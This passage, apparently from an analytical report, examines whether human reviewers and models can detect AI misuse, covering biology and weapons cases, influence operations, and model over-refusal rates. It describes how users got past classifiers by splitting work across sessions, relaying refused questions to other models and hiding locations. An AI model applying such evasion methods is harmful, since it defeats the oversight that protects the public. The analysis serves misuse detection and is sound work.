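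Reading a conversation is different from searching a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. If rarity does affect reviewers in the same way, the reasoning monitor is more valuable than the saving in wages suggests. In the worked example, it raises the share of flags that are real from fewer than one in a thousand, which is much rarer than anything in that comparison, to about one in 13. If reviewers then missed between 7% and 30% of the 86 real cases that reached them, they would find between 60 and 80 of the original 100.

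Airports deal with this problem by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray scans that their staff check. This keeps the staff alert and measures how many of the weapons they miss. A developer could do the same by placing known cases of misuse in its review queue, and could publish how many its reviewers missed without revealing anything about its users.

Software that sorts the queue can also influence the reviewer's judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to assess, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

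A triage reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict before reading a conversation might defer to it in the same way, and would then add little because they would repeat the monitor's errors. The reviewer could just as plausibly become too skeptical. The radiologists had reason to trust the suggestions, but someone who dismisses 12 of every 13 flags may come to expect the next one to be false too. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision would reduce deference, but not boredom or the expectation of another false alarm.

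### Whether a language model could do the reading instead

If human reviewers disagree, tire and defer to software, a developer might do better to have another model review the flagged conversations. Comparisons on identical items give this some support. Wulczyn and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their workers' ratings, and it matched the combined judgement of three workers. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, had ChatGPT and online workers label the same tweets and news articles, some of them about content moderation. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average, at a small fraction of the cost.

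However, the researchers judged accuracy against labels that trained assistants had agreed on, so the study could show that the model beat casual workers but not that it beat trained ones. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) came closer to that comparison by testing professional moderators and several models on videos that advertisers might want to avoid. The moderators scored 0.98 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best model scored 0.91 and cost far less.

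These models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones are much more capable, so the moderators' lead may have shrunk or disappeared. None of these studies included people trying to deceive the reader, as people normally do in serious misuse cases. An attacker can try thousands of phrasings on a model until one gets through, but cannot do this so easily with a human reviewer. A human reviewer may therefore be worth having even if a model is more accurate on average, provided the two make different mistakes.

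Investigators can also use evidence from outside the conversation, but a reviewer who has five minutes and sees only the text cannot. Judging by these comparisons, sorting a large queue by text alone is the part of human review that a model could most easily take over.

### Why child abuse images are easier to find

Searching for images of child sexual abuse avoids much of this difficulty because hash-matching software only has to recognise copies of known images. Suppose, again for illustration, that this software wrongly matches one harmless image in a billion, an error rate so low that the base rate hardly matters. If users uploaded 100 million images a day, it would produce one false match every ten days, compared with 100,000 false flags a day from the classifier in the first example.

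The law is also mainly concerned with what the image shows, so a reviewer does not have to work out what the user planned to do with it. Reviewers do have to judge intent when a conversation seems to describe a planned attack or a weapons project, because someone preparing a crime and someone writing a novel can use the same words.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content, up from 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces in the same period of 2025. The company may report the same user or image more than once, and it sends supplementary reports on the worst cases, so these figures are not counts of offenders or of different images. The US clearing house checks OpenAI's reports before passing them to the police.

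Most of Anthropic's reports also came from hash-matching. Only 193 of the 15,079 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child, which are the cases where someone has to interpret what people write. (The categories that Anthropic lists add up to 14,825, and it does not explain the other 254.) We can't tell from these counts whether grooming is rare on Claude or much harder to find than a known image.

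New images require some judgement because they have no hash on file. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Software had flagged the picture as possible abuse. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

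## Whether reviewers can recognise weapons development

To judge the father's photograph correctly, Google needed to know why he had taken it. Reviewers looking for weapons development often need to know why someone wants to run an experiment, and that person may be hiding the reason. The most detailed evidence on how well reviewers can determine this comes from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which covers five cases in biology and six involving conventional weapons such as rockets and armed drones. Anthropic's investigators could usually work out what people were making, but in the biology cases they could not tell what it was for.

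### Five biology cases

Anthropic says the researchers in all five biology cases were working scientists. It does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. All the researchers got around the controls that keep people in some countries from using Claude.

| Research | What the scientist wanted | What the biology classifier did | Model | How much Claude helped |
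|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application | Blocked it | Not named | Not with the application, but it later edited related documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work off stronger models | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Mainly clerical help |
| Poxviruses and the immune system | A grant application | Let it through | Opus 5 | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
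| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve on them | Let most of it through | Not named | No estimate |
| Toxins | Redesign of toxins by computer, and progress reports | Let most of it through | Not named | No estimate |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Such work can lead to better vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the application said the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated because of this combination, even though the classifier seemed to have blocked every exchange about the application.

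Anthropic kept investigating after the request was blocked, and learned most of the following as a result. The request came from a platform that hid its users' locations and served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers had also built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and the virus research continued. Claude later helped edit documents from the project, which emphasised functions that the altered virus had lost. A reviewer who read only those documents would have had less reason to worry than one who had seen the grant application.

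The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution but used an automatically generated username and reached Claude through rented servers in the US. Over several weeks, the researcher and Claude exchanged thousands of messages about how the virus adapts to mammals. Labels in the data suggested the group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic concluded that the project, though at a very early stage, concerned a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

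Claude's help in that case was mostly clerical because the researcher was using some of Anthropic's weakest models. The classifiers on the stronger models would have blocked the work, so they probably did more than any reviewer to limit the uplift. The investigators contributed by establishing what the project was.

The poxvirus grant application got past the classifier because its author proposed to weaken the virus, but the same findings could help someone who wanted to keep it dangerous. The account looked more suspicious than the science. Someone had opened it with a random email address shortly before using it, and its logins came through servers that a group of banned accounts had also used. It turned out that a reseller was using the account to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, including the grant applicant.

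The venom and toxin research passed the classifier by design. Anthropic built the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These two scientists were working on new compounds that can't spread from person to person, and they described mostly medical aims, such as painkillers. The venom catalogue worried Anthropic because it also covered molecules that could paralyse, and because international assessments had already raised concerns about this type of toxin in the country concerned. The toxin researcher was reporting to a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of the materials vague.

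In most of these cases, the scientist's institution, location or secrecy raised more suspicion than the scientific request. Secrecy about location is limited evidence, because anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to disguise their location to use Claude, whether they are studying a pandemic virus or writing an undergraduate essay. The vague progress reports are more unusual, although a scientist might also write vaguely to protect an unpublished result.

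Anthropic says the bans in the venom and toxin cases were for evading its regional limits, so it could act without deciding what the research was for. If a scientist in London or Boston had asked the same questions, that rule would not have applied, and Anthropic would have had to decide whether the biology itself justified a ban.

The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that Anthropic "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats" and that no legal guardrails exist against such use. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the classifier stopped the original request in only one of the five cases. The other four scientists got at least some of the help they wanted before anyone intervened.

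### Rockets, drones and purchasing

Anthropic's rules forbid users from designing or developing weapons, whatever the reason. A reviewer who can show that someone is building a missile need not decide whether it is for attack or defence. This makes conventional weapons easier to judge than biology, as long as the reviewer can see enough of the work.

A group in northern Yemen tried to prevent anyone from recognising that it was developing weapons. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context makes clear it was the Houthi militia.

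The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They worked on the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. Some of this work looks like civilian engineering. The group started from a freely available autopilot, and people who build their own drones also adjust autopilots and test them in simulators.

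Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole plan. They test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. A reviewer who knew about the earlier sessions would have understood at once what had happened, but to one who didn't, the question could have come from a student rocket club.

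Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built simulation tools that run offline, so it could keep using them after the ban.

The Russian procurement case looked even more ordinary. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and draft requests for quotes in three languages. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors, solar cell material and oxygen equipment for aircrews. The manager also had a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard. Companies send enquiries for such goods every day, and Anthropic says the requests seemed "individually mundane".

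In emails to suppliers, the buyer was an unnamed research organisation. In Russian-language briefings for the director, which Claude also helped to write, the manager openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, with the goods travelling through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". A reviewer who opened one of the emails instead of a briefing would probably have dismissed the flag. Even with the whole account to study, Anthropic could not confirm that every order was for the Russian government or defence industry.

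The other four cases also varied in how much the users gave away:

- A small team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They repeatedly used a location in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the demonstration target. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group, eight did only ordinary freelance work.
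- A researcher in China built a planning tool for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
- Another user in China claimed to be a US defence manufacturer while drafting a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic thinks that the intended customer was the Chinese navy.
- A third user in China, who described themselves as a defence intelligence writer, collected public information about microwave weapons and their suppliers.

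This last user did not build anything, and much of the work resembled that of a journalist or an academic who studies the arms trade. Anthropic based its judgement partly on the user's methods, which it considered professional enough for a state intelligence service, and on the seniority of the officials the briefings were meant for.

Anthropic says it found the rocket, anti-torpedo, drone and radar-jamming projects through internal investigations into suspected weapons work. It does not explain what prompted the investigations. These cases are therefore good evidence of what investigators can recognise when they look for weapons projects, but not of what a triage reviewer would notice in a queue.

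### Why one conversation is often not enough

Dividing a project into small requests makes it harder for both software and people to catch. Anthropic reports that in an Iranian hacking case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over later, smaller sessions, though Anthropic does not say how much less.

A more careful reviewer would not necessarily do better. Most people who ask for help with an autopilot or a supplier are innocent, so a reviewer who sees only that request should usually dismiss it. Someone would have to read the other requests to see when dismissing it was a mistake.

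An invented example shows how much seeing the whole account can help a reviewer. Suppose that ten accounts in a million belong to weapons projects, and that in all ten the user hides their location, works for a military institution and tells Claude to disguise who is buying some goods. Suppose also that each of these signs appears independently in 1% of innocent accounts. A reviewer who can check only one sign will find the ten weapons projects among about 10,000 innocent accounts, while one who can check all three will find the ten projects and about one innocent account.

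This assumes that the three signs are unrelated among innocent users, which is too optimistic. An employee of a Russian military hospital, for example, would have to hide their location to use Claude. If every innocent user with a military employer hid their location, about 100 innocent accounts would show all three signs, which is still few enough for investigators to read.

OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account. According to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI may act on dual-use activity if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". In biology, that can include repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy forbids. In a later post on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has made its safeguards better at using context from other conversations. That post is mainly about hacking, but someone developing a weapon could also split the work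 across conversations.

However, an account does not always represent one person. The Russian drone team had nine accounts. The poxvirus account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an apparent pattern in its history might be innocent questions from several strangers. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier to each user's requests, which helps when the business is honest but not when it is hiding its customers.

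Some of the work may also happen outside the account under review. The Chinese radar-jamming researcher connected the planning tool to a model on a private network, where Anthropic could not see what it was doing. An investigator who read every message in such an account would still see only part of the project.

### What a biologist could conclude from a transcript

Seeing a whole project helps reviewers recognise weapons development more in engineering than in biology. Once Anthropic's investigators had put the Yemeni group's sessions together, they knew it was building missiles and had therefore broken the rules. They also learned a great deal about the bird flu experiments by combining the researcher's messages, but still could not tell whether the researcher wanted to prevent a pandemic or cause one.

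A biologist on the review team could identify the organism and assess how risky the proposed work was, how experienced the user was, and whether the project was only an idea or already had data and samples. They might also notice details that did not fit the stated purpose, such as repeated questions about paralysis from someone who claimed to be developing a painkiller.

From the transcript alone, the biologist could not confirm that the user worked where they said they did, or find out what the institute would do with the results. The biologist also could not discover a purpose that the user's superiors had kept from the user.

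Questions about the later stages of a weapons project would be easier for reviewers to interpret. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn, who says that the main difficulty for experienced actors is often turning a virus into a weapon. Few medical researchers need help with that. Anthropic gives loading biological products into devices that spread them as an example of clearly dangerous activity. But a state programme could ask a chatbot only about the ambiguous early research and complete the later stages without it.

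The biologist may also find it hard to judge how much Claude or ChatGPT helped. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on a test of difficult questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The 36 virology experts who took it averaged 22.1%. A reviewer with similar training could easily be unable to tell whether the model's advice would fix an experiment, and might need to ask another specialist or another model.

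SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a separate assessment with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, the model could give substantial uplift to some people, including experienced laboratory scientists with limited computing skills. A reviewer therefore could not assume that an expert user had gained little from the model.

Even people with long experience of biological weapons can interpret the same evidence differently. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, reviewed Anthropic's report before publication and told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team that investigated the cases, was more cautious about the chikungunya project. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised,"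 he said, though he was concerned that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

Klein's position fits the evidence better. Anthropic established that a project with dangerous potential was under way at a military institute, which is a good reason to withhold help. Weber's description also requires knowing the institute's plans, which nobody could learn from the conversations Anthropic describes. Volz reports that Anthropic chose to be cautious because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences. A ban in these cases therefore meant that Anthropic considered the risk too high, not that it had found the scientist guilty.

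In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential. A link to one of these institutions is therefore a good reason to look at an account more closely, but reviewers who treated it as proof of weapons work would have been wrong about most of the projects.

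The search covered only institutions that Anthropic already regarded as suspicious, so it cannot show how often scientists in friendly countries, or people with no institution, use Claude for similar work.

### People who ask openly

Some people ask dangerous questions without disguising them. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into people who asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Scientists and defence experts later checked whether the answers were accurate and useful.

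Some of these users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder. OpenAI therefore detected at least some of the requests only after ChatGPT had answered them. It suspended the accounts but did not report any of the cases to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

People who ask this openly are probably unsophisticated, as Anthropic points out, but they still matter. OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it could help a novice make and use a known biological or chemical threat, and a novice is the person most likely to ask in plain words. OpenAI puts the GPT-5.6 models in this class. Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra is also rated High, but not Critical. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the work without a person.

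Human review is probably most reliable for these open requests, because the reviewer does not have to uncover a hidden purpose. The reviewer must still distinguish someone who means it from a crime writer or a curious teenager. Mistaking a crime writer for a real threat often does little harm if the only result is a refused recipe, but a ban does more harm, and a report to the police does more still.

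### Whether to vet the scientists instead

The poxvirus, venom and toxin cases helped to persuade Anthropic that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes.

Weber agrees and told Volz that only trusted researchers should have AI tools capable of this level of research. According to Ynetnews, the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that companies should restrict a broader range of biological information to approved users.

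GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training for the life sciences. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and the main safeguard is restricting who can use it. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's plan for the related biodefence programme, lists the kinds of institution that may qualify, including government health teams, national laboratories, trusted academic groups, companies and nonprofit biosecurity organisations. OpenAI can monitor how they use the models and can narrow or withdraw their access.

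The strongest objection is that some scientists would not qualify. OpenAI opened an earlier version of its biology programme only to selected institutions that had service agreements with the company, and told applicants to ask their account representative for a form. A virologist at a small hospital or a university without such an agreement had no representative to ask. OpenAI's newer biology programme is still for vetted organisations, whereas its cybersecurity equivalent also accepts qualified individuals.

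A programme like this could exclude some of the people with the most reason to do the research. Chikungunya mostly affects tropical countries, and laboratories there may lack the money or paperwork to meet an American company's requirements. Some of these laboratories are in countries the company does not serve. If their scientists cannot use the best models to study a local outbreak, patients there may suffer.

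How much these scientists lose depends on what the ordinary models still allow. OpenAI tested its models on harmless requests involving advanced biology. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of them, GPT-5.5 about 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the monitors that check their answers. They still suggest that an unvetted scientist can now get help with most low-risk work, so the loss is greatest in dual-use research, such as the virologist's attempt to rescue a failed experiment with a respiratory virus.

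The category could grow, because Anthropic's venom and toxin cases overlap with research on painkillers and antidepressants. The company acknowledges that potentially harmful work extends deep into areas of medical value. If it required vetting for everything that resembles those cases, it would restrict a large part of drug research to stop a few projects whose purpose it does not know. OpenAI has felt similar pressure. According to The Decoder, its executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often because they might block health researchers.

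It is also unclear how much vetting would have changed Anthropic's five cases. The classifier had already blocked the chikungunya application, and the bird flu researcher was already limited to weak models. Vetting would have made the most difference to the other three scientists. The relay that supplied the poxvirus researcher would have needed access to an approved institution's account, which is much harder to get than a new email address. Vetting could also have excluded the venom and toxin researchers, but only if the programme covered work that Anthropic's classifier deliberately allowed.

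None of this would necessarily have stopped the research. The chikungunya platform was already sending refused questions to another company's model. At least four of the five projects had links to a state, which can pay for its own laboratories and experts. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state programme by other means, according to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Realistically, vetting would make state programmes work more slowly or with worse tools.

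Vetting also requires a company to choose which governments to trust. Anthropic found the chikungunya application suspicious because of a military institute, while OpenAI's biodefence plan lists "defense-science organizations" as possible partners. Weber defends this kind of distinction on the grounds that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. That is a reasonable basis for caution, but it means a scientist's chance of approval can depend on their government's conduct as well as their own.

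Approved users still need some review. A model that does not refuse difficult biology questions will be especially useful to a dishonest employee or to someone who steals an approved scientist's login. But the reviewer's job is easier, because OpenAI knows the user's institution and has examined its plans. OpenAI's biodefence programme also forbids dangerous gain-of-function research, as US government policy defines it. The reviewer can compare the conversation with the approved project and ask the institution about anything that does not fit.

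## Whether reviewers can recognise influence operations

Few people need help with a dangerous virus, so a developer can check who they are first. Far more people ask chatbots for help with political writing, and most of their requests are ordinary, such as translating an article about Ukraine or shortening a comment on electricity prices. A reviewer can learn very little from one such request, because whether a political post is part of an influence operation depends on who ordered it and whose name goes on it, and the text usually includes neither.

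### What gives an operator away

When one person writes as several people, a reviewer has good reason for suspicion. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. The user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI's investigators found six on X, each posted by a different account.

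Operators also disguise where their text comes from. Another user in that report, probably based in Russia, produced content for a campaign that published articles on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research records and found no trace of him. The user sometimes asked for text without em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A site in Ghana published one of the user's articles with the dashes removed, which left the text garbled.

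The most revealing evidence of an influence operation is often its internal paperwork, since the people who run these campaigns have to report to their managers. KPBS (2025) carried a report on Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write social media posts and then performance reviews about that work. In a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a user in Pakistan pasted in instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. A reviewer who reads such instructions can recognise the operation without having to infer it from the posts.

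Most of these signs also turn up in honest work, so a reviewer usually needs a further fact before they mean much.

| Sign | Who else does this | What makes it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of similar posts in one request | Campaign staff, marketers | Accounts that claim to be unconnected publish them |
| Several invented authors | Novelists, teachers | The names appear as bylines on real websites |
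| Prompts in one language, posts in another | Migrants, translators | The user wants to hide their nationality |
| Progress reports pasted in for editing | Any office worker | The reports count fake accounts or attacks on critics |
| Text that matches posts online | Anyone who publishes their own writing | The person posting it claims to be someone else |

### A refused plan and a status report

In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included spreading negative comments about her, accusing her of far-right leanings, and using fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents to send complaints to Japanese politicians. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped.

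At the end of the month the user came back with a status report to polish. It described what was clearly the same campaign, in almost the same order as the plan, and claimed that the campaign had launched several hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont".

Such an unusual phrase is easy to search for. Investigators found it on X, Blogspot (a blogging service) and Pixiv (an art-sharing site), next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. Many of the accounts were created in late October. One X account that used the hashtag had spent part of January insulting a Chinese dissident whom the user's other reports named as a target.

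Those reports also described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The website's name in the reports matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Meta had earlier attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Investigators therefore learned from the transcripts where to look, and public evidence confirmed part of what the user had written.

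Hardly anyone saw the campaign against Takaichi. The videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. These counts are probably incomplete, because platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, according to the user. In another update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

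Much of the work happened where OpenAI could not see it. None of the campaign material OpenAI found appeared to come from ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the conversations. OpenAI also could not check some of the most serious claims, including one that Chinese operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident.

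The account was still open two weeks after the refused request. OpenAI does not say whether anyone had read that request by then. An immediate ban would have stopped the user from using ChatGPT as an editor. But the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI would not have seen the reports that exposed it. Investigators sometimes learn more by watching an account for a while, but the user keeps getting help in the meantime.

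### A think tank made of copied articles

The second investigation began with social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes users who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for comments, mostly in English, with linguistic clues to their nationality removed. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

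Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Investigators followed the links to its website, which listed famous academics such as Francis Fukuyama and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. They checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, on migration, was credited to an Australian food scientist.

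None of the website's text came from ChatGPT, and some of it contained mistakes that ChatGPT would probably have avoided. An article about Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" called it "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The operators avoided such mistakes in their posts by using a chatbot, but to do so they had to write in Russian, in prompts that an American company could read, that they wanted to hide where they came from.

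Other organisations supplied evidence that reviewers could not get from the transcripts. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also reported that the operators had tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic websites.

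Most of the posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, according to Brandt, but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was one of the institute's partners.

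OpenAI could not determine who else was involved. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. They may have knowingly worked with the operators in Russia, or the operators may have deceived them too.

### A research centre and seven journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at news editors. The Russian users mostly asked ChatGPT to help them write reports to an unnamed superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use ChatGPT to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

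The reports led investigators to the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Its operators hired researchers through an invented manager called Mia Clark. OpenAI found more than 60 of the centre's articles, many containing original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). The staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

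The reports also described a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima from a fake education authority address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

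OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given since it began publishing threat reports. The event and the politician's reaction are public, but the claim that a Russian email prompted them seems to come mainly from the operators. They had a reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI found that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Peruvian claim is believable because it is detailed and matches press coverage, but a copy of the email from one of the schools would be stronger evidence.

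The same habit made the operators harder to identify. They claimed credit for work previously linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Politology is a network that grew out of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about it. Lautman notes that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both this operation and Politology.

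The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly, to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and write emails offering them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 of these articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The earliest dated from July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced the bans.

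Investigators searched for the seven names and got a list of publications that they could not have compiled from the transcripts. They rated the articles Category Four and the operation's social media comments Category Two. The comments drew little attention. The activity looked to them like a company running a campaign for a client, but they could not identify the company.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write English that legitimate outlets would publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago. He thinks the Russians used AI mainly to save effort, and that this "helped get them caught".

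### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report adds nine cases, four of them run by or for governments, state propaganda bodies or state media. The rest came from political operators in Bangladesh and Kenya, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, and two companies that sold influence to clients.

| Operation | A clear sign in the transcripts | What led Anthropic to it | Breakout category |
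|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project | Four |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | The same story rewritten with opposite slants | Existing investigations in the region | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, from a Turkish company | Software to run about 1,000 fake X accounts | Internal detection | Two |
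| Russian state media staff and contractors | An order to present unverified claims as confirmed | Internal detection | Not rated |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Users named their institutions and roles | Internal investigation | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | A program named "fake_news_3.py" | Internal investigation | Three |
| Iranian exile opposition network | An order to pose as a real activist | Internal investigation | Two |
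| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood for officials of the United Arab Emirates | Standing orders that named the officials | Internal investigation | Three |

Outside evidence was essential in several of these cases. Most of the Central African content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. All Eyes on Wagner, which tipped off Anthropic, had also found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions linked to a coordinator of Politology's work in the country, according to Lautman. In the French agency's case, investigators noticed that dozens of apparently independent news sites shared hosting. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

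Anthropic may see an operation before a social network could, while the operators are still planning it, but it loses sight of the content once they publish it. The Bangladeshi operator asked Claude for at least 1,500 image descriptions and, because Claude could not draw the images, probably gave the descriptions to another company's model. Investigators found matching videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok but could not identify every channel that carried them. In the Emirati case, Claude helped write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

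### What the reach ratings measure

The Breakout Scale classifies content by where it spreads. Category One content stays in one community on one platform, Category Three content reaches several communities on several platforms, and Category Four content reaches mainstream media. The Peruvian hoax reached Category Five because a politician responded to it.

A higher category does not always mean a larger audience. OpenAI put the campaign for the alleged cult leader at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. The Rybar operation stayed in Category Three even though one of its tweets had more than 150,000 views.

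That tweet also suggests that access to an audience, which a chatbot cannot supply, mattered more than the writing. Another tweet from the same prompt had 57 views. It came from an account with 827 followers, while the account behind the popular one had over 600,000.

A campaign may reach a large audience without persuading it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. None of the ratings above measures that effect.

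The scale can also understate harm to particular people. The exile network's operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts, including people inside Iran. They also built psychological profiles of dozens of people. Anthropic rated the operation only Category Two, but someone in Iran who confided in the impostor could have been in danger even if nobody else saw the conversation.

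### What a triage reviewer could have found

Several of these users described exactly what they were doing. A triage reviewer who opened the right conversation could have recognised, without any research, the plan to attack Takaichi or the operation run by the Bangladeshi user, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

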